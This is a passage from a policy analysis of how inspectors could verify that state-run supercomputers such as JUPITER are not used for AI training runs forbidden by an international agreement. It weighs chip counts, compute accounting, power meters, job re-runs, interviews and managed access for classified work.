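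The ministry would also try to hide the purpose from most people. An administrator would see a lawful reservation, an auditor would see correct hours, and a technician would see a broken chip. None of them would have anything to report unless they knew which model the ministry was training. The formula should therefore use a number closer to the size of the project team than to the size of Jülich's staff.

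A year without an alarm should reassure another government more if the checks were likely to expose a forbidden training run. Suppose American officials think there is a 20% chance that Germany is training a forbidden model. If the checks had an 18% chance of exposing the run, a year without an alarm should lower their estimate only to about 17%. If the checks had a 94% chance, the estimate should fall to about 1%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the host can lower the chance of exposure by keeping its team small.

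The checks would also work better in some countries than in others. Leaks are more likely to reach the public in a country with a free press and independent courts, so Germany would be easier to watch than China. German officials might see little reason to accept an agreement that relied on Chinese engineers to speak out despite similar or greater risk.

An honest host would also have trouble proving its innocence. If a rival falsely accused Germany of using JUPITER for a forbidden run, Germany could publish its audit report and point to its satisfied users, but a guilty host could do the same.

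A genuine leak would also be more useful if someone had the right to investigate it. When Hussein Kamel defected from Iraq in 1995, inspectors were already working there and could check his claims against Iraqi documents and interviews. If an engineer from Jülich made a similar claim about JUPITER, foreign governments would have to ask Germany whether it was true.

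## What would inspectors of the operator need to see, and could it be done?

Inspectors with a right to enter the centre at Jülich could check an engineer's claim about JUPITER without relying on Germany's answer. In an operator inspection, an outside body checks the machine, its records and the staff who run it. The inspectors would need to find out whether the reported jobs did what the operator says, and whether the machine ran anything the operator left out.

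Both are harder to establish when a state controls the machine. People who check a computer's security normally trust someone involved, such as the chip's designer or the data centre's owner. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government gets the designers, the operator and the users to work together against the inspectors. That is a sensible assumption for a public machine, since the host state pays or directs many of these people. As in nuclear safeguards, the inspectors would need an independent way to check the operator's records.

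### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start with the hardware, because the number of chips limits what the machine can do. On a machine with 6,000 nodes, they could compare a list of serial numbers with the nodes in the racks, checking a random sample instead of opening every node. If 1% of the nodes were missing, a sample of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one missing node. That 1% matters because 60 nodes with four chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP at another site in under five months.

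This part is the closest to being ready. Inspectors could begin counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary*, a 2026 digest of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking a building's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

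The count has to stay accurate between visits. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each country to update its register of chips at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working ones until they were destroyed under supervision. Otherwise a host could write off chips as faulty and use them elsewhere.

### One month's accounts

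The next step is to account for the machine's time. In this invented example, the machine has 6,000 nodes and the month has 30 days, or 720 hours.

| Item | Node-hours |
|---|---|
| Total capacity (6,000 × 720) | 4,320,000 |
| Jobs from vetted projects | 2,600,000 |
| Maintenance | 200,000 |
| Idle time | 300,000 |
| Unexplained | 1,220,000 |

The unexplained time is 28% of the month, equivalent to about 1,700 nodes running continuously for an unlisted user. The inspectors convert this to training compute by multiplying the node-hours by four chips per node, 3,600 seconds per hour, 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 35% utilisation. The result is about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

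A gap like this would justify questions but would not prove a breach. The operator might attribute 900,000 of the node-hours to national weather service jobs that never went through the access programme. That would leave 320,000 unexplained, still enough for a run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The inspectors would then ask about failed jobs, staff tests and the laboratory director's own projects.

How small the gap has to be depends on the agreement's limit and on how long the host is willing to wait. The table shows how much of the same machine's time a run at each limit would take.

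| Size of run | Node-hours | Share of 30 days | Share of a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 20,000 | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 200,000 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,000,000 | 46% | 3.8% |

With a limit of 10^25, inspectors could use rough accounts to detect a run that the host tried to finish in a month. If the limit were 10^24 and the host were patient, they would have to account for more than 99.6% of the year. Few supercomputing centres, even honest ones, could explain their idle time that precisely.

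The 10^23 row matters because Scher and colleagues set a separate limit there for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Their draft therefore covers, at least on paper, a ministry that adapts DeepSeek-R1. JUPITER could reach the limit in a little over three hours, and node-hour accounts would be far too coarse to detect the training.

A careful host would also avoid leaving a gap in the accounts, perhaps by having the operator record the ministry's jobs as rainfall simulations. But those records would be false statements about particular jobs, which inspectors could test.

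### Power and network readings

Electricity meters are a good way to detect computing time falsely recorded as idle. Suppose that a node on the invented machine draws 2.5 kilowatts when busy and 0.6 when idle, and that staff switch nodes off for maintenance. If the operator had recorded the missing 1.22 million node-hours as idle, the machine should have used about 7.4 gigawatt-hours that month. If those hours had really been spent training a model, the meter would show about 9.7 gigawatt-hours, or 31% more. The inspectors would need to install and seal the meter themselves and check for other power cables and generators.

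Meters are much less useful if the operator says the nodes were running demanding simulations. Finer measurements might help, because training has a pattern of calculation and communication that can appear in power use and network traffic. According to MIRI, inspectors could learn what innocent work looks like by watching sample jobs, but indirect methods like this are hard to make robust against cheating. Baker and colleagues treat simple workload classification only as a supplement, because it is too coarse to show that a particular kind of training didn't happen.

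Inspectors can also compare the time a job took with the time it should have needed:

expected chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour per chip × utilisation)

If our biologist declares a training run of 10^22 FLOP, inspectors who assume 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in AI training, would expect it to take about 1,400 node-hours. At 35% utilisation it would take about 2,000, leaving 600 node-hours unexplained even though her declaration was honest. If all 2.6 million vetted node-hours on the invented machine came from training jobs like hers, the same error would leave 780,000 node-hours unexplained, almost four times what a run of 10^24 FLOP would take at 35% utilisation.

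Inspectors can't assume a lower utilisation, because an efficient host could then run extra work undetected. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That might work for a company with one large model, but it would be harder at Jülich, where hundreds of teams, some with student members, write their own programs.

An agreement could instead restrict what the machine can do. Scher and colleagues mention limiting the speed of connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. But large climate simulations need fast connections too, so this would make a supercomputer unfit for much of its ordinary work. They also mention restricting numerical precision. A part of JUPITER that could use only 64-bit numbers would train AI about 19 times more slowly, so a 14-day run would take about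 nine months. This might suit a section reserved for physics, provided the host couldn't remove the restriction, but the biologist would have to work elsewhere.

### Testing what a job really did

Inspectors can't examine every job, so they would take samples. If a forbidden run used a share s of the month's node-hours, and the inspectors picked k node-hours at random and asked what each one was for, then:

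chance of missing the run = (1 − s)^k

Ten samples would miss the example's run of 1.22 million node-hours only 4% of the time. For a run of 10^24 FLOP within the month, the inspectors would need about 63 samples to have a 95% chance of picking part of it. If the host spread that run over a year, the inspectors would need about 780. All this assumes that they would recognise the run when they saw it.

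To make that possible, the operator would have to keep each job's program, input data and regular snapshots of its progress. The inspectors would pick two snapshots, rerun the program from the first and check whether the result was close to the second. Researchers have developed this method mainly for AI training. Baker and colleagues note that a cheating operator might be able to fake results it never computed, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this.

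The re-run would have to be done on a computer that both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues describe a small "trusted cluster" for which the inspectors supply and guard the chips, while the host controls what leaves the room. The host could check that only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail, came out and that the model, data and code stayed inside.

Research machines pose a problem because so much of their work isn't AI. Baker and colleagues briefly suggest that a host could move these jobs to ordinary processors, or that inspectors could either develop a re-running method for each type of simulation or study the code and decide that it isn't AI. They also suggest a common-sense test, under which an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. That test would be less useful on JUPITER, where inspectors would expect to find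 large weather simulations.

Open research makes these machines easier to inspect, though. A climate researcher who plans to publish her code and results may not mind if inspectors read them first. For her jobs, they could check the code and results directly instead of using the trusted cluster.

### Talking to the staff

The operator's staff may know who asked for a job and why. Inspectors could ask several administrators separately about the month's largest reservations and compare their answers with the records. Baker and colleagues propose showing employees the parts of a declaration that they should know about and asking whether those parts are correct. The two governments would agree on the range of questions beforehand, so that an interview about node-hours didn't stray into chip designs.

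Interviews can catch people who intend to reveal nothing, because several people have to tell the same false story. But a small team that had practised its story might still go undetected.

Scher and colleagues' draft allows a researcher's home state to oversee inspectors' interviews, to prevent misconduct by the foreign interviewers. A German administrator who accused the German government would then have to do so in front of one of its officials. Inspectors would learn more if they could choose whom to interview and speak to them alone.

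### How often, and what sets off an inspection?

Because JUPITER could reach 10^24 FLOP over a weekend, the meters would have to run all the time. The inspectors would also need the job records at least daily, though the operator could give them a digital fingerprint of each day's records instead of a copy. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if somebody changes the file, so if the inspectors later asked to see the records, they would notice if the operator had altered them.

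A fingerprint forces the operator to commit to a version of events on the day, before it knows which jobs the inspectors will choose. It doesn't prove that the records were true.

The political procedures could take longer than the training. In the draft agreement, a country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. In five days, JUPITER could perform 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The complaining country may then request a challenge inspection, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council has approved the visit by consensus. Each country can receive at most 20 of these visits a year.

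The council's first members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own laboratories, while Germany could not. Each could also veto decisions of the agreement's technical body, apparently including a decision to shut down an American machine because inspectors couldn't verify its use.

Negotiators could reduce this problem by writing into the agreement that certain events lead to an inspection without a vote. For example, inspectors might get same-day access whenever a sealed meter stopped working or unexplained time passed 100,000 node-hours, half of what a run of 10^24 FLOP would take. This wouldn't force a host to let inspectors in, but a refusal would be an obvious breach.

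Triggers would also produce false alarms, and a broken meter shouldn't be enough to stop a weather forecast. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in increasingly strong steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause. On a research machine, the first automatic response could be a visit and a pause for the largest jobs, while other jobs keep running.

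### How ready are these methods?

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness against a host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Size of the machine, missing chips | Almost immediate, with access | No information about jobs |
| Comparing job records with capacity | Gaps in the accounts | Soon, with access | The operator writes the records |
| Power and network meters | False idle time, unusual patterns | Basic meters exist; finer analysis needs research | Training may resemble other heavy work |
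| Re-running sampled jobs | False descriptions of jobs | Research stage, especially for simulations | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | Possibly everything a chip runs | Years | A state may defeat them |
| Staff interviews | Purpose of a job | Soon, with access | A small, loyal team |

Chips that reliably recorded their own work would solve many of these problems. Baker and colleagues think current chips probably aren't secure enough against a state, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Scher and colleagues, citing earlier research, expect better security features to take two to five years. Adding them might mean replacing the chips. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume, replacing the chips in a 24,000-chip machine would cost $720 million.

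Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judge, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that countries couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They propose combining monitoring hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work.

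These estimates come from design studies, not from trials at a supercomputing centre. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for their working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed. They say states could probably get around the technical checks until research has progressed a lot. Scher worked on three of the four documents discussed here, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, worked on two, so agreement among the documents is weaker evidence than it would be if four separate teams had written them.

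Another problem is that Baker and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. If we take 2,000 chips for 60 days as the minimum, that is 120,000 chip-days. The 14-day run on JUPITER would use 336,000 chip-days, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 33,000. Even if the research goes as well as they hope, it may produce checks that can enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP on research machines but not one of 10^24 FLOP.

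### What the draft agreement would mean for a research machine

Scher and colleagues' draft covers any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, with no lightly checked tier for science. Its list of examples includes "every supercomputer". Countries would declare these machines within 120 days and accept continuous on-site checks of how operators used them. The draft lists inspectors, cameras, meters, features in the chips, declarations by the operator and re-runs of declared jobs as possible methods.

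If the biologist planned a training run above 10^22 FLOP, Germany would have to report it in advance, with her code, her data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at Jülich would then have to approve the run in writing, and she could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology.

The same rule would apply to the German ministry, because the draft covers training by governments as well as by anyone in their territory, which is the main difference from user vetting. The ministry couldn't avoid the check by using Germany's share of the machine, since the duty to report depends on the size of the run, not on whether anyone applied for time.

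If the technical body decided that it couldn't verify how a machine was being used, the operator would have to switch off the AI chips and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This puts the burden of proof on the host, and it could seriously disrupt research, because nobody yet has a reliable way to tell training from every kind of simulation. A strict technical body might have to close JUPITER in the agreement's first year, while a lenient one would accept some risk of cheating.

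### Secrets and managed access

Inspectors with full access to a public supercomputer would see patients' records, companies' designs and perhaps military work. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect such secrets but still let inspectors find out what they need to know. For a computer, they usually need to know how large a job was and whether it trained an AI model, which they can often determine without reading the data.

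**Users' private data.** Suppose a hospital uses JUPITER to train a model on brain scans. The inspectors would need to know the program, the number of chips and the time used. They could re-run a short part of the training on the trusted cluster and receive only a pass or fail. The draft agreement goes further for runs above 10^22 FLOP, giving the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data, although they may not remove any of it. Access programmes could make inspection a condition of use, but the patients would not have signed those conditions. European data-protection law would probably require a clear legal basis and strict limits for such inspections, and some hospitals might prefer to keep their data on smaller machines.

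**Classified jobs.** The same approach could in theory work for a weapons simulation, because inspectors only need to know that the job wasn't a large training run, not how a warhead behaves. But the host would have to load its secret program onto chips supplied by a rival and trust that only a pass or fail result could leave the room. No weapons laboratory is likely to do that with today's technology. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites rely more on automated checks and give foreigners less physical access. They acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other countries may see special treatment as unfair.

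**Inspectors as spies.** A host might also worry that an inspector would steal a design or that a meter contained a hidden transmitter. Escorts could accompany the inspectors, who would read the meters' records on site, and the host could take apart a random sample of the meters before installation. For challenge inspections, the draft lets the inspected country approve the members of the team, which helps to keep out known intelligence officers but could also keep out the best engineers. Some information would still leak, since a rival could learn even from a list of job sizes which fields a government was investing in. Such a leak seems tolerable at a university but much more serious at Los Alamos.

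These protections can also defeat the inspection. If the host could withhold any job by calling it secret, the ministry would classify its training run. Managed access therefore needs a rule for computing time that the host won't explain. The inspectors could count all of it as possible training at the machine's full speed, and the host would have to keep the total below the limit. On the invented machine, that would allow less than 200,000 secret node-hours under a limit of 10^24. The inspectors would have to keep a running total of this time across months.

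### Cost and undeclared machines

Inspecting one machine wouldn't cost much compared with building it. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, so keeping two inspectors on site at all times would take about ten. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. A small trusted cluster and meters for 6,000 nodes would add to the cost, but the larger expenses would probably be lost computing time, storage for the snapshots and developing tests that don't yet exist.

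An agreement could also save money by inspecting small machines less closely. There are many more university clusters than machines like JUPITER, and a chip count may be enough for the smallest ones.

A harder objection is that the host could train its model somewhere else. No inspection at Jülich can show that Germany hasn't put 1,000 chips in an unmarked building. Baker and colleagues note that a system of checks is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a sensible cheat will look for that part. Beyond a certain point, stricter checks on research machines would push cheating to hidden ones.

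Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100s. Detection is less certain at about 1,000 and may become quite difficult below 100. On the earlier assumptions, a host would need about 900 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year and 90 to reach 10^24. Agencies might therefore miss a hidden site large enough to break the higher limit, and could easily miss one just large enough to break the lower limit.

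Inspection at Jülich would still have some value, because a host that had to hide a site would need to buy chips secretly, find a power supply and employ people to run it, and the site would take a year to do a job that JUPITER could do in two weeks. If an agreement also tracked new chips from the factory, as the draft proposes, the host would have trouble getting them. Without that tracking, thorough inspection of research machines would mostly constrain governments with no other source of chips.

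### Three ways to treat secret work

Negotiators would have to decide how to handle machines that a government also wants to use for classified work. They could let inspectors examine the whole machine, limit inspections to a sealed-off civilian part, or keep classified work out of the tier.

| Design | What inspectors could check | What the host could still do unseen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
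| Inspect the whole machine | All chips and jobs, with limits for secret ones | Use whatever time the secrecy rules exempt | Risk to classified information |
| Inspect a sealed-off civilian part | All jobs in that part, and the barrier | Anything the closed part is large enough to run | Separate networks, storage and power |
| Bar classified work | All chips and jobs | Much less, if inspectors have full access | The host needs another machine for secret work |

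**Inspecting the whole machine** gives the most complete record of its use, because every node-hour must be accounted for. It suits JUPITER and Isambard-AI, which mainly do open research. At an American weapons laboratory, inspectors would need technology that could check a secret job without revealing it, and the government would probably refuse inspection until that technology had a long record of success.

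**A sealed-off civilian part** is a possible compromise, but its value depends on the size of the closed part. If the invented machine had 4,000 open nodes and 2,000 closed ones, the closed part would contain 8,000 chips and could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six weeks. To keep it from reaching that total within a year, negotiators would have to limit it to about 225 nodes. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, they would have to limit it to about 22. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the two parts couldn't work together and that nobody moved nodes between them.

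Separate machines make a better barrier. The Livermore laboratory already runs Tuolumne for open work alongside the classified El Capitan. An agreement could place Tuolumne in the tier and El Capitan under whatever rules the agreement had for military computers. If it had no such rules, the separation would protect the laboratory's secrets but would not limit the training it could do on El Capitan.

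**Barring classified work** is the simplest to check. If the operator refused to explain a job, inspectors could treat that as a breach without arguing over whether the secrecy was justified. Harack and colleagues also list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, where possible, as a best practice. Without inspectors, the bar would be just another promise by the host. The training limit would also have to keep applying to any machine that a government took out of the tier.

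For Germany and the United Kingdom, barring classified work and allowing inspection of the whole machine looks like the best choice, because they would lose little by accepting these terms for their research machines. The United States would find the terms harder to accept for machines in the Genesis Mission, which serves outside scientists and security agencies on the same platform. It could still offer individual machines, but it would first have to remove the users doing classified work from each one.
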